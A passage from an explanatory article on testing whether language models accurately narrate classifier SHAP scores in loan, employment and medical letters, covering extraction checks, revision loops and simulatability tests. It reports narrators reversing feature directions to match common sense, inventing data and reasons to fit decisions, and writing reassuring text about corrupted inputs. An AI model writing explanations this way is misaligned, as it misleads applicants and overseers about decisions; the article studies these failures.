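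The check also doesn't cover the reasons that narrators add. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to judge these reasons by their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is under a language model. They altered 47 reasons by hand to make them less sensible, and perplexity fell for only five. But when narrators explained false scores, the perplexity of their reasons did not reliably rise, probably because a good narrator can write something sensible about almost any score. He and Martens also got uninformative results and dropped the measure, which at best would have shown how plausible the reasons were.

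### Give the narrator false scores

A narrator may follow the table closely only when it agrees with common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the top four features and flipping the sign of each score, without telling the narrators. With genuine scores, the narrators had got no more than about 4% of directions wrong. If they had followed the false scores equally well, about 4% of the directions in their texts would have matched the originals. The actual figure ranged from 15% for Mistral Large to 31% for GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the narrators had changed many of the false directions back.

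In the student data, the narrators most often corrected the score for past failures, which the false scores showed as helping a pupil to pass. The corrections happened to be right, but the narrators had no information to confirm this. If a data error had led a forest to predict better chances for pupils with past failures, the prompt could be identical to the doctored one. The narrator would then make the same correction, and the text would hide a fault that an explanation should reveal.

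*DISSOLVR* (2026), a system that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, was tested differently. Its developers replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialised one, kept the prompt template the same, and compared the two sets of narrations. The sets had little in common, which rules out a narrator that ignores the scores and writes the same chemistry explanation each time. It doesn't show that the text is "strictly faithful" to the scores, as the developers concluded. New scores put different features at the top of the prompt, so the narrations would differ even if the narrator got every direction wrong.

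### Where narrators go wrong

In the autumn of 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues at the University of Antwerp applied the extraction check to four datasets, covering the German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students. They trained a random forest on each dataset and selected 100 people from each who had received an unfavourable decision. Five narrators explained each decision from the top three SHAP scores, once with the protected attributes in the prompt and once without, producing 2,000 narrations of each kind. A further set had one protected attribute swapped, for example "male" for "female".

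The extractor was a Grok model, from a company that had made none of the narrators. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. With the protected attributes in the prompt, the average accuracies were:

| Narrator | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
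| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These figures are per feature, and each letter should cover three. If the direction errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's letters and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would contain at least one.

In 86% of the direction errors, the narrator presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Claude did this with 3% of favourable features and the smaller models with 51% to 59%. Some values in the German data, such as having no checking account or a "critical" credit history, are easy to get wrong because they sound bad but had favourable scores. GPT-4o mini never got these values right.

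Van den Bulck and colleagues traced the errors behind the group differences to two main mechanisms. In one, the language model describes a feature's effect according to general assumptions instead of the scores. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience had a favourable score in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed the score's direction in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That is a reasonable belief about employees, but the forest had given the opposite result.

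In the other mechanism, the narrator distorts the facts to fit the decision. For a third of the pupils sent to remedial classes, all three top scores were favourable, which can happen when the average case is already past the threshold. Mistral Large and Ministral described some of these favourable features as risks, telling pupils who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes misstated the data as well. It told employees with outside job offers that they had few, and treated this as a sign of low confidence.

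The study's thresholds probably made this second mechanism more common than it would be in practice. The researchers assigned remedial classes to any pupil with a predicted chance of failing of at least 10%, so many of these pupils had little in their data to suggest they would fail. But a lender with a strict threshold would face the same problem.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* audits a loan case that looks similar. An applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the model predicted a 94% chance of default. Phi-2, the small language model that wrote the explanation, attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and venture, although all three had scores that lowered the risk. It never mentioned the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score. The audit attributes the reversals to Phi-2's prior beliefs about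 credit. That would explain the reversal for the venture, but hardly anyone believes that a good income makes default more likely. All three reversals would make sense if Phi-2 was generating reasons to support the 94% prediction. This is one case from one small model, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

### Why some groups get worse letters

A language model can explain predictions less accurately for some groups even without information about who belongs to them. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience, the value whose effect GPT-4o mini kept reversing. Its letters gave the correct direction of the top-ranked feature's effect for 37% of women and 70% of men. The figures were 34% for younger employees and 67% for older ones. When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older, accuracy hardly changed (32%), so the cause was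 their work history, not the age in the prompt.

Withholding protected attributes does not solve this problem and sometimes made it worse. GPT-4o mini invented employee data in 6 of 38 cases when the attributes were in the prompt and in 20 when they were missing. The study found 19 significant differences in accuracy between groups or versions of the prompt. None involved Claude or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for such differences to show.

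The protected attributes did cause other differences in what those two narrators wrote. Claude assured 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The assurance was true, but it took up space in a letter of at most 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants covered 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote to boys in a slightly less positive tone than to girls, and the difference disappeared when the researchers withheld the pupil's sex.

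The three accuracy measures would miss a claim that the prediction depended on a feature the classifier never received. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its letters to pupils in poor health, and in nearly half of those mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. Health was not an input to the forest, and the prompt included this information. Since health has no SHAP score, the claim cannot count as a wrong direction. The value check even counts the pupil's health as correctly stated. A checker needs a separate rule against naming any feature outside the classifier's inputs as a cause.

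The study used one English prompt template, and the language models that wrote its explanations were not the strongest available at the time. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 with the protected attributes withheld showed no significant differences between groups, and with 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small differences.

### Templates and rule-based checks

The safest text comes from a template, such as "Your [feature] counted [against you / in your favour] more than any other factor." A program fills in the blanks from the table, so the values, directions and ranks are right as long as the program works, and the text includes no reasons beyond those in the template. The wording still needs care, because any mistake in it is repeated in every letter. For example, "The main reason for the refusal was [top feature]" would be false for everyone whose top feature counted in their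 favour.

A language model can also write the explanation, and the template can replace it if it fails a check. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* recommends three checks: every feature the explanation names must be in the prompt, every direction it states must match the score, and it must mention the top feature. Together, these checks would have blocked Phi-2's letter.

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a fault-diagnosis system with six such rules. One requires every number in the explanation to match a number in the supplied facts after rounding:

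|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

A number in the text passes if it is within half a unit, in its last decimal place, of a number in the facts. If the facts contain 0.704, then "0.7" passes because it is within 0.05, while "0.71" fails because it is 0.006 away and the limit is 0.005. The rule does not check what the number refers to. A loan letter that wrongly gave the applicant a 25% risk and the lender a 70% threshold would pass, because both numbers are in the prompt.

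*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a system in which language models explain a program's choice of credit cards. Alongside its prose, each model must supply a list of claims with the evidence, names and numbers that each claim relies on. The checker reads only the list, so an explanation with a false number in its prose will pass if the model leaves that number off the list. The checker can also be too strict, rejecting "2400.0" when the evidence contains "2400.00".

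Before any revision, the checker rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gupta warns that these are not rates of false statements. Most rejections came from a rule about which type of evidence each type of claim must cite. Returning the errors to the narrator for one revision raised the share of accepted claims from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude. A second revision, tried only with Claude, produced no clear gain.

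The system deletes any claim that still fails. This could be risky for a loan letter, because the deletion might remove the most important factor even though the remaining sentences are all true. A check for coverage should therefore come after the deletions.

*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) describes a workflow in which a language model explains why one payment has a different fraud risk from similar ones. Before the language model writes anything, a program picks the comparison payments and confirms that the SHAP scores add up to the classifier's output. Each piece of evidence gets an identifier, and another program later checks that the text cites evidence that supports it. If the text fails, the language model gets one chance to revise it.

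All 900 test runs of the workflow passed. Without the workflow, the same model used SHAP in 53% of its runs and found suitable comparison payments in 2%. In one case it compared a high-risk payment with other high-risk payments and named the amount as the strongest signal. The workflow compared the payment with lower-risk ones, found that the amount raised the risk of those too, and attributed the difference to the customer's recent averages. Both answers may be right, but only the second addresses why the payment was rated riskier than the lower-risk ones.

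The 900 passes are less impressive than the comparison because the workflow instructs the model to produce what the validator checks for. Dou and Cao say the validator checks consistency with the recorded evidence, not whether the diagnosis is correct in business terms. They tested one simulated dataset, one tree model and one language model.

Checks can also cover what the prompt leaves out. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the top four scores made up on average 72% of the total absolute score, so the prompt left out the other 28%. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires the baseline, the cited contributions and a remainder to add up to the stated estimate, so a reader can see how much the cited features leave unexplained. In simulations, where the researchers know which features matter, the same audit tests whether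 the text cites those features. Few other checks on narrations go beyond the score table.

### Revision loops and stronger narrators

A narrator can correct many of its own errors if somebody points them out. He and Martens started with 100 narrations, 30 of which contained errors according to the extractor. They tested several ways of sending feedback to the narrator:

| Feedback to the narrator | Texts with errors after two revisions (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
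|---|---|
| Which feature is wrong, and whether in value, direction or rank | 3 |
| The same, plus a language model's instructions for fixing it | 9 |
| The same, plus advice on making the text flow | 28 |

Claude did well with the vaguest feedback, perhaps because it could find the right answer in the prompt. DeepSeek needed the instructions, which reduced its faulty texts from 14 to 5. Advice on flow undid most of the gains because it sometimes encouraged the narrator to regroup the features or reverse a direction to match common sense. An editor, human or machine, who sees only the prose could easily cause the same errors.

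When He and Martens allowed ten rounds of revision, most narrators stopped improving after about two. Many of the texts still flagged were arguably correct, and the extractor had misread them. Letting five extractors vote reduced Claude's faulty texts from three to one but made DeepSeek's results slightly worse, because weaker extractors could outvote it.

The reported gains may be somewhat too high. The researchers began with the worst of four batches of narrations, to leave room for improvement. In the main experiments, they also used the same language model as both narrator and extractor. The loop stopped when the extractor found no errors, and they used its final count to measure how well the loop had worked. An error that the extractor consistently missed would remain through every round and never be counted. Using a different extractor for the final count would be a fairer test.

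Asking another language model which text is better can be unreliable. Gupta found that GPT-4o chose whichever text came first in 83% of comparisons and tended to prefer narrations written without the detailed evidence. GPT-4o had not seen that evidence itself, so it could judge little except style.

The simplest remedy is to use a stronger narrator. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that institutions with less money will send worse explanations. At the batch prices they list, though, a 250-word letter from a 2,000-token prompt costs roughly half a cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is little to spend on a loan decision. Data protection seems a more serious obstacle, because a lender that wants to keep applicants' records on its own computers may have to use a smaller model.

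Lenders can also make the language model less likely to invent reasons by computing the scores relative to approved applicants, or by letting it write that the top factors were favourable but the risk was still above the limit.

### Errors in the scores and errors in the text

Even a flawless narrator passes on whatever is wrong with the scores. Suppose the scores give the right direction for a share a of features, meaning the direction in which the feature really affects this classifier's output. The narrator reports a share b of the scores' directions correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of directions in the text that are right about the classifier is

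ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The second term covers the cases in which the narrator reverses a wrong score and so gets the direction right by accident. With the Antwerp figures for b and invented ones for a, the results are:

| Narrator's direction accuracy | Scores 100% right | Scores 90% right | Scores 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.2% (GPT-4o mini) | 71.2% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| 98.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 98.6% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
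| 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% |

If 90% of the scores have the right direction, replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude raises the share of correct directions in the explanations by 22 percentage points. A perfect narrator would add only one more point, and one direction in ten would still be wrong. If each letter described three features, 27% of letters would have at least one wrong direction (1 − 0.9³), but the extraction check would report 100%.

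*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports problems with both the scores and the written explanation. The system rescaled the SHAP and LIME scores and averaged them, although the two explainers disagreed about the order of the features. The audit describes the combined ranking as an artefact of the rescaling. Phi-2 then reversed some of the directions. Even if it had reported them all correctly, its letter would still have listed the factors in an order that neither explainer produced.

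A narrator's errors are not independent of the errors in the scores, because narrators tend to change the scores that look odd. Suppose 10 out of 100 directions in the scores are wrong, and a narrator reverses eight directions, six of them wrong. Its text is right about the classifier 94 times out of 100, compared with 90 for a perfect copy, although its direction accuracy is 92%. Now suppose the classifier does behave oddly and all eight reversed directions were correct. The direction accuracy is again 92%, but the text is right only 82 times.

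Telling these situations apart requires running the classifier. The extractor has already turned the letter into a list of claims, so a program can test each claim by rerunning the classifier. This can catch a wrong direction whether it came from TreeSHAP or from the narrator.

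## Check whether the explanation helps anyone predict the classifier

A loan letter can contain only true claims and still leave the applicant with a wrong idea of how the classifier behaves. It may omit the one fact that matters, or use a phrase that people read in different ways. A simulatability test can reveal this. It has four steps:

1. A reader sees a case and the classifier's output for it.
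2. The reader predicts the output for a changed version of the case, such as the same applicant with a shorter loan.
3. The tester reruns the classifier on the changed case to find the right answer.
4. The tester compares readers who had the narration with readers who did not.

gain = share of correct predictions with the narration − share without it

This tests the scores, the narrator's report of them and readers' understanding of the wording all at once. A failure in any of the three can reduce the gain, so after a poor result the tester needs the separate checks on the scores and the text to find the cause.

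### Why "both factors contributed equally" fails

For the payment from a new device with a foreign address, the output was 1 and each sign had a Shapley score of 0.5. Suppose a reader knows that the classifier is AND, the average or OR, and considers them equally likely. What would the output have been if the customer had used the usual phone but the address had still been foreign?

The answer is 0 for AND, 0.5 for the average and 1 for OR. Without a narration, any guess has a one in three chance of being right. The narration "The new device and the foreign address contributed equally" is true of all three functions, so the chance is still one in three and the gain is zero. Some readers will take "equally" to mean that each sign supplied half of the output and guess 0.5, which is right only for the average.

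The sentence does rule out some classifiers. Suppose the classifier might also look at the device alone or the address alone, which makes five equally likely functions. Without the new device, their outputs are 0, 0.5, 1, 0 and 1, so the best guess of a reader who hasn't seen the narration is right two times in five. A narration of either one-sign classifier would name only the sign it uses, so the reader would predict correctly. For the other three, the reader still has a one in three chance. Overall, the reader would be right (1 + 1 + 3 × ⅓) / 5 of the time, or three times in five. The gain of 20 percentage points comes entirely from the classifiers that use one sign.

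The sentence "Either sign alone would have been enough" is much more useful, because a reader who knows this about OR can predict every case. But if a narrator guesses and writes it about AND, the reader will confidently predict 1 when only one sign is present and the answer is 0, and would have done better without the letter.

The results also depend on which features the tester changes. If the classifier ignored all of them, readers could answer every question correctly by repeating the original output.

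### Experiments with people

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much errors in an explanation affect people's predictions. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, which was hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch that mattered. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

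The researchers shifted the heat map for some groups, so that it covered only part of the right stretch:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. An explanation that was 70% correct therefore had almost no value, and making it less accurate did little further harm. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance.

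Even the perfect heat map helped only some of the people who saw it, and the others stayed near 50%. When Baer and colleagues asked the 51 people in this group what pattern the AI used, only 14 named it. The heat map showed them where to look but not what to look for, and a list of important features has the same weakness. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI matched their performance only when the heat map was fully correct, so readers of a faulty explanation could not tell that they had failed to understand.

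The study shows that readers' success need not change in proportion to an explanation's accuracy. But it used heat maps instead of prose, and its 70% refers to overlap on a curve, so a letter with 70% of its directions right could still be useful.

The closest human evidence on narrations of SHAP scores is one question in the comprehension test by Martens and colleagues, which asked how a credit model's decision would probably change if two features rose or fell. With a narration, 64.7% of participants answered correctly, compared with 48.5% with a SHAP plot. However, each question concerned a different applicant, so the narrated cases may have been easier. Every participant had an explanation, so the test can't show whether either format was better than none.

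*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reports that people predicted better with explanations. Participants saw a language model's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and predicted its answer to a related question. They then made predictions after also seeing the model's own explanation. When language models made the predictions instead, the gains were about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without explanations. The predicting models could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often.

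In that study, the model that gave the answer also wrote the explanation, so the explanation could reveal information that the model treated as true and would use again. A language model given only a table of scores has no such information about the classifier.

### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model, usually called a judge, read the explanations instead. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of scores put into words with other explanations. Hong and Roth built 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Three small language models answered both questions. The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first answer.

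Some explanations came from an explainer that computes SHAP-type scores for the sentences and words of the passage. A template then quoted the top-scoring sentence, named the top-scoring word, or did both. Alternatively, GPT-4o mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence. The other explanations were the answering models' own, either a justification written after the answer or step-by-step reasoning written before it. The table gives the gain in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, in percentage points:

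| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template with top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite of the evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The fluent rewrite lost most of the benefit of the plain template, which suggests that adding a narrator mainly to improve the style can make an explanation less useful. But the test favours the template, because the judge's prompt did not include the passage. A template that quotes a sentence from the passage gives the judge part of the text it needs to answer the second question, even if the sentence reveals nothing about the model.

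In one of the examples, the quoted sentence says that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewrite keeps the patent but drops the invention. If the second question asked when Woolf invented the method, only the template would contain the answer.

Hong and Roth tested part of this by quoting a random sentence from the passage to the judge. For Llama 3, the gain was 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-scoring sentence, so the scores did help identify useful text. Leaked text can't explain everything, because the template that added the top word to the same sentence gained only about half as much. But when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, the sentence template's gain for Llama 3 fell to 3.9 points, so the size of the benefit evidently depends a great deal on the judge.

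Step-by-step reasoning remained the best explanation with either judge, and another check suggests why. The researchers gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers:

| Source of the reasoning | Gain for Llama 3 | Gain for Mistral | Gain for Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

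Each model's own reasoning was the best guide to its answers, but only by a small margin. The gain averages 21.5 points when the reasoning comes from the same model and 19.6 when it comes from another, so about nine-tenths of the benefit does not depend on which model wrote the reasoning. Most of the benefit probably comes from information about the passage. In one successful example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

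Lenders could adapt this check by training a second classifier on the same data, writing a narration of its decision on the same applicant, and testing whether that narration helps readers predict the first classifier. Any improvement in their predictions would come from facts about the applicant, general knowledge of lending, or behavior that the two classifiers share.

The researchers also trained a small language model to imitate each answering model, with or without explanations in its training data. Adding sentence-template explanations changed the imitator's score by only −1.0 to +0.2 points, while adding reasoning raised it by 15.3 points for Llama 3 and 3.3 for Mistral. Evidently, an explanation can help a judge with one prediction without much improving an imitator trained on it.

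### When the judge ignores the explanation

A language model can sometimes predict a classifier's output by doing the same task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked judges to predict text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was wrong half of the time. A judge that always gave the true class would score 50%. On several datasets, judges who knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%, so they must have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of its mistakes.

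Explanations then made little difference. LIME importance scores produced a small but statistically significant gain with the main judge. On film reviews, the judges' predictions matched the true class nearly 100% of the time with every prompt. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation linked "dentist" to dental qualifications and another used words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", but the judge scored 71.2% with each. Explicitly telling a judge to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

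Hiding the class names stops the judge from classifying the text itself, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing those names. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", then supplied an explanation that only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon". It beat every genuine concept-based explanation in the test, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

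They recommend using extra cases that the classifier gets wrong, and including a deliberately empty explanation that leaks the labels. For loans, a tester should also look for changes with surprising effects. If the forest counts a "critical" credit history in the applicant's favour, a judge that relies on common sense will predict the wrong direction, so an accurate letter can improve its predictions.

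A gain near zero may mean that the explanation was useless, or that the judge didn't use it. *ConSim* (Poché et al., 2025) treats language-model readers as an approximation of human readers that can justify a later study with people. It cites evidence that the two kinds of study tend to reach similar conclusions, but does not present one as a replacement for the other.

Explanations also affect stronger judges differently from weaker ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two language models' explanations of their own behaviour on five judges, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The original explanations did not improve the judges' predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weak judges but misled the strong ones, because they contained specific predictions that were often wrong. A bank that tested its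 letters only on a weak judge could conclude that such training had worked.

### A narration written for another case

The largest set of tests on narrated SHAP scores comes from Lukassen and colleagues. They trained a model to forecast one French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 narrated its forecasts for 60 weeks, and the same two language models served as judges. Across five experiments, they made 2,730 judgments:

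| Task | Correct without narration | Correct with narration |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated for the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing three features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a corrupted input | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences is statistically significant. The "without" results in the first two rows come from the same task with the same information, so the 3.3-point difference between them shows how much noise there was. The narration changed both results by less than that.

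Only the experiment that changed three features tests simulatability in the sense used here. The researchers altered the three features with the largest SHAP scores, for example by moving an earlier week's consumption up or down by 25%, and reran the model. Judges had to predict whether the new forecast would be higher than, lower than or within 5% of the original. With or without the narration, they did not do very well compared with the 46.7% they would have got right by always answering "higher".

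The result is weak evidence against narrations. The judges had the SHAP scores either way, so the experiment measured what the prose added to the table, whereas an applicant normally gets the prose alone. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit, and its data are compatible with either a slight harm or a considerable gain. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 independent answers with the narration and as many without it, and these judgments weren't independent because they all concerned the same 60 weeks.

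The tasks that involved estimating the forecast's error are different, because SHAP scores describe how the model reached its forecast. Even a perfect description of that may not show how far the forecast was from the truth.

In the placebo test, the same two judges rated each week with no narration, with the right one and with one written for a different week. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.81 with no narration, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy hardly differed, at 45.8% with the wrong narration. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence, whatever its content.

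That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The increases are small, and the one for the wrong narration narrowly missed statistical significance. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right narration but only to 3.71 with the wrong one, while GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the right narration and rose to 4.09 with the wrong one. The averages for the right and wrong narrations are similar partly because they combine the two judges' different patterns. Still, a narration describing another week should make a careful reader less confident, and it did not lower either judge's confidence.

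A lender can run the same test on people by giving some of them another applicant's letter with the feature names left in place. If they feel as well informed as everyone else, feeling well informed is not evidence that the letters work.

### An accurate account of a corrupted input

The only clear effect on accuracy was harmful. For the final experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the consumption figures for all 60 weeks, making the previous weeks' use implausibly low in the cold season and implausibly high in the warm season. They reran the forecasting model and SHAP on the false figures and had the narrators describe the new scores. The judges had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

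The judges recognised 30% of the corrupted inputs without a narration and 15% with one. Most of the fall came from DeepSeek-R1, which dropped from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o recognised only 5% even without a narration, and 1% with one. The narrations made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable, which also slightly improved their answers for genuine inputs, from 95.0% to 98.3% correct.

The lender's formula, 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.4c, shows how an accurate narration can give false reassurance. The refused applicant had values of 0.2 for income, 0.5 for years in the job and 0.9 for debt. If a clerk mistakenly enters the income as 2.0, the output rises from −0.11 to 1.00 + 0.15 − 0.36 = 0.79, and the lender approves the loan. Relative to average applicants, the SHAP scores are +0.70 for income, 0 for years in the job and −0.20 for debt. These scores and the base value of 0.29 add up to exactly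 0.79.

Even if the applicant does not have the high income on record, a narrator could correctly write that it was the strongest factor in their favour and easily outweighed the debt. The text would describe the scores accurately, and the scores would describe the classifier accurately. The letter would even help a reader predict the classifier, since lowering the recorded income would lower the output. SHAP scores add up to the output for any input, including an impossible one, so a narrator always has material for a coherent story.

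Another reason the electricity narrations sounded reassuring is that their prompt asked how much confidence a lay reader could place in the forecast and supplied the model's average error on the test weeks. Average error on ordinary weeks doesn't show how wrong the model will be on a week unlike any of them. It was a poor guide even for one of the genuine weeks. GPT-4o wrote that the reader could "reasonably trust the prediction" within about 25 kilowatt-hours, but the forecast was off by 33.

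A separate program can catch many of these errors before the narrator writes anything. Income in the lender's data runs from 0 to 1, so a range check would catch the 2.0. Lukassen and colleagues suggest putting a warning outside the narration, preferably before it, because a narrator might otherwise blend it into the story. A range check would miss an income of 0.7 entered in place of 0.2, so applicants also need to be able to see and correct the recorded values.

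We don't know how far the 30% and 15% figures apply to people. The experiment used two language models as judges, one household and one type of corruption. The researchers think fluent text might reassure people even more easily, but someone who knew the house might notice at once that the winter figures were absurd.

### What preferences and ratings measure

Most studies of narrations ask readers whether they like them. These ratings matter because people may ignore an explanation they find tedious or confusing, but they are a poor guide to what people have understood, and sometimes even to how they behaved. In the comprehension test by Martens and colleagues, 72.1% of participants felt that narrations helped them understand predictions faster, but on average participants took 10.6% longer to answer questions with a narration than with a SHAP plot. The extra time may have been useful, since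 they also answered more accurately with narrations.

Ratings also depend on whom the rater has in mind. Of the data scientists surveyed, 38.9% thought narrations made them more confident in their own understanding, while 91.7% thought narrations would make a general audience more confident. Five of the data scientists objected that the narrations made assumptions that might be wrong. A lay reader who sees only the narration has no way to notice this problem.

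Some ratings don't come from people at all. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and narrates the SHAP scores. They report "human-aligned" scores of 0.807 for the narrations and 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP scores. A language model gave these ratings. They average four qualities:

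| Quality | SHAP text | Narration |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The narration's advantage came almost entirely from criteria other than faithfulness. Its prompt included extra material (clinical notes, medical thresholds and a knowledge base), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turning scores into prose. The judge's preference was fairly stable across 30 versions generated from one patient's data, but it may not hold for other patients.

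The prompt also forbade any mention of SHAP or the system's internal mechanics. In a sample narration, high blood urea, low urine output and low oxygen raise the patient's risk of death. A doctor could find this medically sensible without learning which parts describe the classifier and which come from the notes or the knowledge base. The usefulness rating was supposed to cover whether the text helps users predict the model's output, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict it. They could have asked doctors how the predicted risk would change if the same patient had normal urine output, then rerun the classifier with that change to check their answers.

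## Consider designs in which the explanation takes part in the decision

The explanations tested so far all describe a decision that the classifier has already made. A developer can instead build a classifier that needs the explanation to produce its output, for example by adding up terms that the applicant will also see. This is the appeal of Rudin's proposal to use readable models from the start. But a component can carry information not described by its label, so these designs need testing too.

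### Print the terms that the model adds

An additive model gives each feature its own function and sums the results:

output = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, and each function can be a straight line, a curve or a series of steps. The lender's formula, 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.4c, is a simple case with no constant, since its b is an input. If the lender prints +0.10, +0.15 and −0.36 beside the refusal, the applicant sees the exact numbers the program added, with no separate explainer that could introduce an error.

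The printed terms still depend on the zero point chosen for each function. The lender could add 0.3 to everyone's income term and subtract 0.3 from the constant. Every output would stay the same, but the refused applicant's income term would be +0.40 instead of +0.10. Developers often choose the zero point by shifting each function so that it averages zero over the training cases. This gives the lender program Q, whose terms match the SHAP scores against average applicants. Those numbers are the basis of the decision if the lender runs Q, but they only measure it if the lender runs P, the original formula. A letter that includes the terms should also state what zero means.

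The cost of this design is that no feature can change the effect of another. Suppose a payment is suspicious when the card and the shop are from different countries. With g for the card's term and h for the shop's, any additive model obeys

[g(home) + h(home)] + [g(abroad) + h(abroad)] = [g(home) + h(abroad)] + [g(abroad) + h(home)]

The left side adds up the two harmless combinations, and the right side adds up the two suspicious ones. Since the totals are equal, the model cannot put both suspicious payments above a threshold and both harmless ones below it. It gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if all four are equally common. Adding a term for "card and shop are from different countries" solves the problem, and the bank can print that term like any other, but a model that needs hundreds of such terms is no longer easy to read.

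### Show the classifier only the selected words

A printed sum is also impractical for text, since a review of 200 words would need at least 200 terms. A select-then-predict model divides the work between two programs. A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, and a predictor receives only those words, with blanks in place of the rest:

S = selector(x)
output = predictor(x_S)

S is the set of chosen positions, and x_S is the words at those positions. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the selector together with the program that makes the prediction, and rewarded the selector for choosing few words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a version that trains them separately. A network called the support model learns the task from whole texts, and its attention weights or gradients give each word an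 importance score. Another classifier then makes the prediction from the top-scoring words.

In the second version, importance scores are part of the decision, because different scores would give the predictor different words and might change its output. But the scores describe the support model. They do not show how the predictor used the words, and its output may not have depended on most of them. The design guarantees only that the predictor never received the other words. Saying that "the system decided from these ten words alone" would be misleading, because the selector processed the whole text.

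### A selector can pass on the answer by position

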